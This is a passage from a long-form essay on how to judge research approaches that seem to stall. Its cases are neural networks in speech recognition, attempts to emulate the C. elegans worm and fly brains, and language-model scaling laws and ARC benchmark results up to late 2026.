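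This was the kind of separate test that Mayo recommends, and it was well designed. Yet the improvement that came a year later kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixtures. The test result and the later improvement can be consistent. Suppose a scorer gives the right sound the best score in 80 per cent of frames, and a recogniser takes the majority over nine frames. The majority is wrong only 2 per cent of the time if the mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if all nine frames share the same mistake. Making the frames independent therefore removes most of the errors. A better scorer also helps, though less, since one that is right in 90 per cent of frames halves the errors even when the mistakes are shared. Wegmann and Gillick had themselves said that better acoustic models would still help. Their own error rate fell from 18 to 12 per cent when they used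 ten bell curves per state instead of one.

### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained a deep network to look at the audio and give the probability of each state. A hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state. Bayes's rule supplies it, up to a factor that is the same for every state:

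f(x | s) ∝ P(s | x) / P(s).

The recogniser divides the network's output for each state by how common that state is, and uses the result in place of the mixture's score. Both recognisers learned from the same 309 hours of calls. On calls from NIST's 2003 test, the error rate was 27.4 per cent with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5 per cent with the network, a reduction of about a third. Both figures are higher than IBM's 15.2 per cent because these recognisers made a single pass over the audio and did not adapt to the speaker.

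This comparison is better evidence of what had held the method back than AlexNet's win in 2012, when the network, the data and the hardware had all changed together. By 2013 the reduction on Switchboard had passed 40 per cent. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field.

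In principle a mixture with enough curves can approximate any distribution of sounds, so the obstacle was probably learning from limited data. The IBM team had seen no benefit from using more than about 10,000 states with mixtures, but its networks used 32,000. Saon and colleagues suggested in 2015 that each mixture needs enough examples of its own state, while a network shares what it learns across all states. The networks also took in about 11 frames at a time, so they may have dealt with some of the dependence that Wegmann and Gillick had found.

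Fortner was therefore partly right. Recognisers with Gaussian mixtures do seem to have been close to their limit on conversational speech. But the statistical method as a whole, with its states and its language model, could still improve a great deal. Whether the 2011 system was a repaired version of the old approach or a new one depends on how broadly someone defines an approach. The same question arises with language models.

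### Reaching human accuracy

In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past results and predicted that systems would match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. The next year, Microsoft announced that its system had done so. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported an error rate of 5.8 per cent for the system and 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers. To get the human figure, the researchers added the test calls, without comment, to a weekly batch of recordings that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft. The firm handled them as usual, with one person transcribing and another correcting. Earlier papers had put human error at 4 per cent, a number that went back to a "personal communication".

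IBM disputed the claim a few months later. It hired three transcribers, who listened to the calls several times, and a fourth who checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for IBM's newest system. The gap was much wider on the CallHome calls, where the best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8 per cent and the system 10.3 per cent. Saon and colleagues at IBM also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, which favours a system that has already learned their voices.

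Later in 2017 Microsoft cut its error rate by another 12 per cent, to about the level of IBM's best transcriber. The developers who reported the 4.3 per cent result acknowledged that most of the speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, and that they had tuned some settings on the test itself. "Human level" also depends on how hard the human transcribers try, and *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) describes earlier estimates as "somewhat murky". Still, errors on Switchboard had fallen by roughly two thirds since 2004. Accuracy close to that of professionals was clearly attainable for calls between strangers, though the machines of 2017 had not reached it on family calls.

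### Why a better method can start out worse

Researchers were using neural networks for speech recognition well before 2011. In the 1990s several of them, including Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan, combined the networks with hidden Markov models, though networks with many layers became trainable only later. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1996), Bourlard, Morgan and Hynek Hermansky defended methods that do badly at first.

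Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restated the argument by treating a recogniser's error rate as a function of all the choices in its design. Researchers change one thing at a time and keep the changes that lower the error rate. Eventually they reach a local minimum, as a network can in training. To get to a better design they have to accept higher error rates for a while, as a walker has to climb out of one valley to reach a deeper one. Bourlard's (1995) abstract, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, mentions a line of work that raised the error rate to 130 per cent before it eventually improved recognition.

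Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose the established method had an error rate of 35 per cent when it was new, and 20 improvements have since each removed 3 per cent of the remaining errors, bringing the rate down to 19 per cent. A new method that starts at 28 per cent is better than the established one was when it was new, but makes almost 50 per cent more errors than the established one does now. With 20 improvements of the same size, the new method would reach about 15 per cent.

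A workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 1996 produced a comparison of this kind. ISIP, a speech research group, records the best results of four teams:

| Team's subject | Starting error rate | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network combined with a hidden Markov model | 64.9% | 59% |
| Pronunciation | 46.4% | 45.3% |
| Speaking style | 54.8% | 53.7% |
| Sentence structure | 46.2% | 45.4% |

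The neural system had the worst final score but improved the most, removing about 9 per cent of its errors while the others removed about 2 per cent of theirs. The teams did not all start from the same recogniser, and a weak system is easier to improve, so the table does not show that neural networks were the better approach. But the final scores alone would have made them look much less promising than they turned out to be.

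A young method's defeat is weak evidence against it, because nearly all methods, good and bad, lose their early comparisons. If 90 per cent of sound methods and 99 per cent of flawed ones lose, then by Bayes's rule a defeat lowers the probability that a method is sound from 50 per cent to only about 48 per cent.

The argument has the same weakness as Duhem's, since the supporters of any failing method can say that it will overtake its rival after more development. They need evidence for this, such as faster improvement than the rival's or a fair comparison after similar amounts of tuning. The 2011 result also shows that a new method can sometimes avoid an early period of worse performance. Seide, Li and Yu kept the states and much of the other machinery that researchers had refined for mixtures, so their network benefited from that work and outperformed the mixtures immediately.

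Outsiders also seldom learn how many attempts have failed. Hermansky and Morgan, who had both reviewed and edited papers, had rarely seen anyone submit a negative result, and they suspected that researchers mostly censored themselves. That makes it hard to tell whether a method has failed after many serious attempts or has had only a few.

### When effort follows the winner

Young methods can fall further behind when a rival method's success draws researchers away. Lu and colleagues measured this movement in their 7.2 million computer science papers with an index of how unevenly attention is spread over keywords. The index runs from 0 (perfectly even) towards 1. It stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent.

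They also labelled each author each year by the subfield of most of their papers (AI, systems or theory) and counted 918,862 changes of label. About 54 per cent of the changes were into AI. That majority is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who alternates between two subfields adds to the count in both directions, but moves into AI still outnumbered moves out by at least 70,000. The people most likely to move were moderately established mid-career researchers, who could otherwise have trained students in the subfields they left.

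Reviewers' confidence in their own judgements also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, in a sample of 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences find it harder to match papers with people who know the subject. This would probably harm unusual work most, although they did not test that.

The study shows where attention went but doesn't establish whether the neglected ideas deserved more of it. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that computing power and investment grew at the same time, so the Transformer may not have caused the shift. Researchers can also have good reasons to leave a method.

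It is hard to tell from the record whether researchers left a method because it failed or because something else succeeded, since in both cases there are few recent papers and the benchmark scores are old. Lu and colleagues note that deep learning itself was a minority programme for decades, so its long stall involved fewer researcher-years than one would expect from its length.

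## Simulating the 302 neurons of a worm

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a brain on a computer by copying how its neurons connect and behave. It is an even clearer case than deep learning of a long stall during which little work was done. The economist Robin Hanson considered emulation the most likely route to AI. Its simplest test case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but 25 years later nobody had a faithful simulation, and some observers concluded that emulating a human brain was centuries away. The failure is much less informative than it looked once we count the people, money and instruments devoted to the problem in those 25 years.

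### Kaufman's estimate

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, made this argument in a forum post, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), and pointed out that computing power could not be the obstacle. The 1986 map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and about 600 gap junctions, which pass electric current directly. In a simple model, updating all of them a thousand times a second takes about 6 million multiplications each second, which a desktop computer of the 1990s could do.

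Kaufman found only three projects that had tried to simulate the whole worm. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), a fuller version of his argument, reports that a team at the University of Oregon never published a paper on its planned simulation, and that the Perfect C. elegans Project seems to have stopped after an initial report in 1998. Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that backed away from a poke on the head. But the group did not know how strong the worm's connections were, so it had a machine-learning algorithm search for strengths that produced the right movement, which Kaufman called "kind of cheating".

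He concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. To get a figure, he guessed that the worm would take another ten years, that a human brain would need 100 times as much discovery, and that early success would attract ten times as many people. Counting from 1986, this gives

(100 / 10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years.

In the fuller version, he counted from the first simulation projects, about 15 years earlier, and got 250 years. He said the uncertainty was huge.

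The formula multiplies calendar years, so each year nobody works on the worm adds ten years to the estimate for humans. The factor of 100 is also open to dispute. One reader thought most of the difficulty lay in understanding what individual cells do, in which case solving the worm would solve most of the problem and larger brains would soon follow. Kaufman expected a long gap between the worm and larger brains, because worms are thin and transparent, learn little and have a nervous system whose structure hardly changes, but he agreed this was not strong evidence.

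### Two failed forecasts

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, replied in the same thread that he was working on the worm and expected to finish in two or three years. When another reader asked for a more exact forecast, he gave a 76 per cent probability that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020. He split the remaining 0.2 per cent between a 0.16 per cent chance that the problem was hard enough to take eight years and a 0.04 per cent chance that some upheaval would disrupt the research. Other readers told him he was far too confident. He accepted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but did not change his numbers.

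Both forecasts failed. Dalrymple abandoned his project, Nemaload, in 2012. OpenWorm, an open-source project that Stephen Larson helped start, continued, but in 2015 he told CNN it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. In 2021 another forum post, also titled *Whole Brain Emulation*, reported no significant progress in ten years and repeated Kaufman's conclusion. Within a week several people from the field, including Dalrymple, had replied, and the writer added that a shortage of researchers and money was a main reason for the slow progress.

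A forecaster who gives an outcome 1 chance in 500 and then sees it happen has almost certainly reasoned badly somewhere. But Dalrymple's forecasts depended on his method, the available instruments and somebody continuing the work, so their failure does not show which of these caused it.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In a simple model, a neuron works like a perceptron's output unit and becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Each weight is the strength of a connection, positive if the connection excites the neuron and negative if it inhibits it. A wiring diagram, or connectome, records which connections exist and roughly how many synapses each one has, but not the thresholds or the true strengths, and often not the signs.

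Changing only the signs of the synapses can reverse what an animal does. If a touch sensor in the head inhibits a neuron that drives the worm forwards and excites one that drives it backwards, the worm retreats from an obstacle. With the signs swapped, the same wiring makes it push into the obstacle. If all 5,000 chemical synapses could have either sign, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Biologists did know some of the signs. But the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman that David Hall, who had helped collect the original wiring data, advised against simulating the worm at all with the existing measurements. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed.

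Worms can learn to associate a temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman argued in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the strengths of the existing connections must change. A simulation with fixed strengths cannot learn, so researchers also needed the rule by which the strengths change, which nobody knew.

The instruments of the time could not measure these values across a whole nervous system. Biologists obtain a connectome by slicing a dead animal and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. To measure a living neuron's electrical behaviour, they used patch clamping, which requires placing an electrode on each cell. According to a 2025 history of the attempts in the magazine Asterisk, a skilled researcher can do this for about three neurons at once. The worm also has to be held still and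 partly dissected, so the method cannot record its neurons while it moves around.

Modellers therefore filled in the missing numbers themselves. In 2014 journalists reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind into a small robot. Kaufman found that the robot's maker had apparently set every connection to +1 or −1.

### The signal atlas

Dalrymple had planned to measure the missing values directly using optogenetics, in which researchers alter an animal's genes so that light can switch its neurons on. He wanted to switch on single neurons thousands of times, record how the others responded, and build the simulation from these responses instead of the wiring.

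About ten years later, four physicists and neuroscientists at Princeton carried out a version of this plan (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*). They held worms still under a microscope and activated one neuron every 30 seconds. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. Across 113 worms, the team measured 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,314 showed a reliable response by a strict statistical test.

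The team then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with signs estimated from the genes that each neuron expresses. The simulation matched the measurements less well than assuming the same average response for every pair would have. Its R² was below zero, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team next fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the connectome. The agreement improved but remained poor.

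Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate outside the synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. In mutant worms whose release of these proteins is impaired, signaling between neurons matched the wiring diagram better than it did in ordinary worms. Fifty-three pairs of neurons showed a clear response in ordinary worms but none in the mutants, and these signals took effect within seconds.

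These results are good evidence of a limit to simulating the worm from its synaptic wiring alone. If a signal travels outside the synapses, no choice of connection strengths will make the model send it to the right neurons. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the team fitted the strengths with a simplified model of the neurons, and a more detailed model might do better. The limit also does not extend to emulation in general. The team's measured responses, which include signals outside the synapses, predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the connectome did. Dalrymple had correctly identified which measurements were missing, although he was badly wrong about the date.

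### Counting the effort

Kaufman's 2011 post lists everyone he could find who had worked on simulating the worm, 16 people in all. If each had spent two full years on it, the total would be 32 researcher-years. In the model of unknown difficulty, with the same assumptions as before, 32 researcher-years without success lower the probability that an approach can work from 50 to about 47 per cent. At five years each, it would fall to 44 per cent. A mid-sized company does about as much work in a few months as these researchers did in the 25 years that impressed observers.

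Nemaload was also tiny. Dalrymple put its full budget at about $1 million. By his account, he received roughly $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and then roughly $100,000 from investor Peter Thiel, who lost interest. He later said he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be, and even more overconfident that others would continue it. He thought people did very little work toward uploading a worm from 2014 to 2017. Once or twice, a student on a summer internship looked into it for a month, and he guessed that this made up 3 to 8 per cent of the world's effort. If so, the world spent between about one and six person-years on the problem in those four years.

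Dalrymple argues that progress was slow because the project was a poor choice for an academic career. It required advances in at least six fields, including genetic engineering, optics and computer vision. A partial simulation would not have made a good paper, since biologists could answer most of their questions about the worm more cheaply by studying a few neurons at a time. The worm is also too distantly related to humans to attract much medical funding.

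Someone whose forecasts have failed has a motive to blame a lack of support, and Lenat made a similar defence of Cyc. But Cyc had 2,000 person-years of work behind it, and nobody could say how much more it needed to reach critical mass. With the worm, anyone can count the people who worked on it, and the experiment Dalrymple wanted to do turned out to be possible. The wider field is still small. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any animal's brain.

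More money alone would probably not have been enough to meet the 2014 deadline, however. The calcium sensors that became standard appeared between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes fast enough to follow a whole worm brain improved greatly in the same years. NeuroPAL, a set of coloured labels that lets researchers identify each neuron, came in 2021. The European Union's Human Brain Project had far more money, about €1 billion from 2013, and did not reach its goal of simulating a human brain. Most neuroscientists had thought that goal unrealistic from the start, so the failure is weak evidence about the worm project, but it shows that a large budget cannot make up for missing measurements.

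### What researchers can measure now

| What a simulation needs | Around 2011 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | One map, pieced together from five worms | About ten maps of individual worms |
| Sign and strength of the connections | Unknown for many synapses | Measured responses for most pairs in the head |
| Activity during movement | A few neurons at a time | About half of the neurons at once |
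| Signals outside the synapses | Largely unmapped | 461 matches between neuropeptides and receptors, but no simulation includes them |
| How learning changes the connections | Unknown | Partly understood |

Simulations have improved too. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, models 136 of the 302 neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags toward an attractive chemical. But the team checked only five of the neurons against electrode recordings, and it fitted the properties of the synapses to recorded brain activity.

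In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, without using the wiring. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In the best-behaved type of network, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend continued, accurate predictions over 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Worms are cheap to keep, and a laboratory that automated the recordings could plausibly reach that number.

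The existing measurements of wiring, molecules and activity also come from different animals, a weakness that Boyden and Körding (2025) consider central in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may fail even if its principles are right. They propose taking all these measurements from the same worm, and repeating this for many worms.

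### Flies in 2026

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, carries commands to the muscles, so modellers can now trace a signal from the eyes or taste organs almost to the legs. Within days people posted videos in which the fly's connectome seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The system that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had trained on a single track, made little use of its visual input and failed on other tracks.

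Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had released a more serious demonstration in March. In it, a virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined existing models. The brain is a simulation of about 140,000 neurons that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. Shiu is on Eon's team and also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. A handful of these set the speed and direction of movement, and separate controllers turn those settings into steps.

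Eon openly describes the shortcuts it took. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The simulated visual system runs but hardly influences what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the company warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The walking looks lifelike because its controllers learned to imitate real flies, so the gait is no evidence about the brain model.

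Shiu's brain model is better evidence for emulation than the video. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets the strength of each connection to

(number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × c,

where c is one constant for the entire brain. When Shiu's team activated the neurons that sense sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active, as they do in a real fly. With a single adjustable strength for some 50 million synapses, the team had little room to force that result. The wiring therefore does seem to contain a good deal of information about simple reflexes in the fly, though the worm atlas shows that it can also leave out a lot.

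### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, Brunton, Abe and colleagues released an experiment that shows how misleading lifelike behaviour can be. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they built a neural network wired like the worm's and connected it to the virtual body of a fruit fly. After training with deep learning, the network made the fly's body walk convincingly. The researchers called the result a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature that combines parts of different animals.

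A worm has no legs, and its nervous system did not evolve to coordinate six of them, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. A network with enough adjustable numbers can learn many kinds of movement, and the wiring underneath may then matter very little. Passing a test is poor evidence that a simulation has the right brain if a simulation with another animal's brain can pass it too.

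A convincing crawl is weak evidence that a simulated worm is faithful to the real animal, as Bayes's rule shows. Suppose a simulation has a 10 per cent chance of being faithful. If 95 per cent of faithful simulations crawl convincingly, and so do 90 per cent of unfaithful ones that have had enough training, a convincing crawl raises the probability only to 10.5 per cent. Correctly predicting how a real worm responds when someone silences a particular neuron is stronger evidence, provided the simulation was never trained on such data. If 95 per cent of faithful simulations would get this right but only 5 per cent of unfaithful ones would, a correct prediction raises the probability from 10 per cent to 68 per cent.

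Zanichelli and colleagues make the same distinction. They define a simulation as matching an animal's outputs, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They compare a simulation to a language model trained on a person's diary, which can write in the person's style but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions.

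The digital sphinx also affects how to interpret the older worm projects. The Hiroshima group had searched for connection strengths that would make its simulated worm retreat from a poke, so the retreat was hardly a success for emulation. Failure to find such strengths would likewise have been only weak evidence against emulation. For most of the 25 years that Kaufman counted, nobody could run a test that emulation would clearly pass or fail.

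### What would count against emulation

Kaufman proposed a test for worm simulations in 2014. Researchers train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, then scan and simulate worms from both groups. If each simulated worm responds as its original had learned to, the scan must have captured something specific to that animal, because a generic worm model could not match both groups. Boyden and Körding suggest a complementary test, in which researchers disable an ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles into a cell) in the model, predict the effect, and then make the same change in a living worm to check the prediction.

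Failure on these tests would be weak evidence against the approach today, because the measurements are still incomplete. It would be much stronger evidence after a project had recorded nearly every neuron in thousands of moving worms and mapped the wiring and molecules in the same animals. If the models still could not predict the effect of a new intervention, and more data had stopped reducing their errors, missing data would no longer explain the failure well.

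Supporters could still say that the model needed more biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, particular proteins and glial cells, which surround and support neurons, among the features whose importance nobody knows. Any of these might matter, but a field that adds another feature after every failure, without predicting how much it will help, would be degenerating in Lakatos's sense. Research groups can guard against this by stating in advance which level of detail they expect to be enough.

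Simulating the worm may not settle whether a human can be emulated. Light penetrates only about 750 microns into brain tissue, so microscopes can record every neuron only in very small brains. Emulating a human will therefore require inferring how most of the neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Researchers can test such inferences in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where they can measure structure and activity in the same animal. So far they have mostly used synapse counts and estimates of whether each synapse excites or inhibits, which worked for some reflexes in the fly but poorly for the worm as a whole. If inferences from far richer maps, with the molecules at each synapse labelled, also failed in all three animals, the case against human emulation would be much stronger than the one Kaufman made in 2011. That would be true even if someone had by then simulated the worm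 from recordings of its activity.

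## The scaling of language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models have had far more people and money behind them than the simulated worm, so a lack of effort can't explain a slow period in their progress. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the approach. In late 2024 journalists reported that larger models were bringing disappointing gains, and many people concluded that the approach had reached its limit. Within two years, language models had solved the puzzles that their best-known critic had designed to expose that limit. But these models had been through a second kind of training, so both sides could say they had been right.

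### The 2020 scaling law

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of its training, on a huge collection of text. Researchers measure the result by the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability p to "chocolate", its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. It would be 1.39 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.69 if the probability were always 50 per cent.

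At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If the designers divide the computation C well between a larger model and more text, the loss is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. The small exponent makes progress expensive:

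| Increase in computation | Loss compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further 11 per cent cut requires ten times as much again. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their power laws implied diminishing returns, so a critic who points out that each step requires more computation than the last has not yet found a departure from those laws. Progress would stall only if the loss stopped following the curve, or if the next point on the curve cost more than anyone would pay.

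An 11 per cent cut in loss can also be a larger share of the possible improvement, because no model can predict text perfectly and the loss therefore has a floor above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this floor, L∞, in the law L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, which it treats as a description of a limited range of experiments rather than a universal theorem. If the floor were 1.5, a fall from 2.0 to 1.78 would remove 11 per cent of the total loss but 44 per cent of the loss above the floor.

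The 2020 team also estimated where its curve had to fail. Its recipe increased the size of the model much faster than the amount of text, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much text could support. The team put this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), but warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It conjectured that a Transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much computation in 2022, and later models reached a lower loss still. This numerical forecast of a limit was too pessimistic, apparently because the recipe for dividing computation between model size and text was wrong.

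### The Chinchilla revision

Under the 2020 recipe, a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

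The DeepMind team blamed the discrepancy on the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters. Engineers usually lower this rate gradually over a run. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the usual schedule gives the best loss only if it ends when training does, so a reading taken partway through a long run underestimates what a shorter run could have achieved. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation and rejected it, because its experiments arrived at DeepMind's recipe even with a constant learning rate. It traced the discrepancy to three other causes, including a warm-up period that was too long for small models and settings not adjusted to each model's size.

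For two years, the best available measurement of what scaling could do was therefore based partly on badly chosen settings. A laboratory that used the 2020 recipe to train a much larger model would have got less for its money than it could have, and might well have blamed scaling rather than the settings.

### Chollet's puzzles

A lower loss does not translate simply into ability, and Kaplan and colleagues left open how the two were related. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore leave a task score near zero for years and then raise it abruptly.

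François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that most tests measured the wrong thing. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a system that has seen many similar problems can score well without much of it. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to remove that advantage. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering other puzzles helps little, and most people need no training to solve them.

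ARC scores rose only slightly as pretrained models grew, which suggests that scale was not making the models much more intelligent in this sense. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, scored about 10 per cent. In a talk that year, Chollet said that scale had increased about 50,000-fold since 2019.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public set of puzzles, so the comparison with older models was somewhat unfair. The version it released in April 2025 scored only 53 per cent on a medium setting, but that was still ten times GPT-4o's score. All the models had received the grids as text, so an awkward format can't have been the main reason the earlier ones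 failed.

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation made two harder versions. The current scores come from the results page of ARC Prize:

| Version | What the solver faces | Early scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles with one main rule | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grid puzzles in which several rules interact | Under 5% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
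| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Small games without instructions | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% |

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, lasted about six months before a model scored almost 100 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (2026), a blog post from the spring, reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, and presented this as a sign of how far models still were from people. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 2 September GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent, so the spring scores had not shown a lasting limit.

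ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry only its written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9 per cent when the test set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning. With its hidden reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

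Human testers are still much cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 and covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost at least $139 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was less impressive than the company had hoped. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects the accounts. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to expect a model significantly better than the last. Employees who had used Orion said that it improved on its predecessors, but far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at programming. Some of them blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had partly made up for the shortage with text written by older models, and Orion came to resemble those models.

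Ilya Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to persuade the field to scale up, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded a company with much less money than its rivals, and, as Obsolete pointed out, this message suited him. Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author on the Cyc paper, read the same reports as confirmation of what he had been saying since his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". But while Sutskever thought researchers should find something else to scale, Marcus thought neural networks lacked explicit symbols and rules, which no amount of scaling would supply.

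OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it scored much higher than GPT-4o, with 71 per cent against 54 on a test of graduate-level science questions and 37 per cent against 9 on a mathematics competition. But o3-mini, a small model trained in the new way, scored 80 and 87 per cent on the same tests at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months.

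In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The result is hard to treat as a verdict against language models, though people often cite it as one, because the question did not define the current approaches. A respondent who expected little further progress from pretraining but a lot from reasoning training could reasonably have given either answer.

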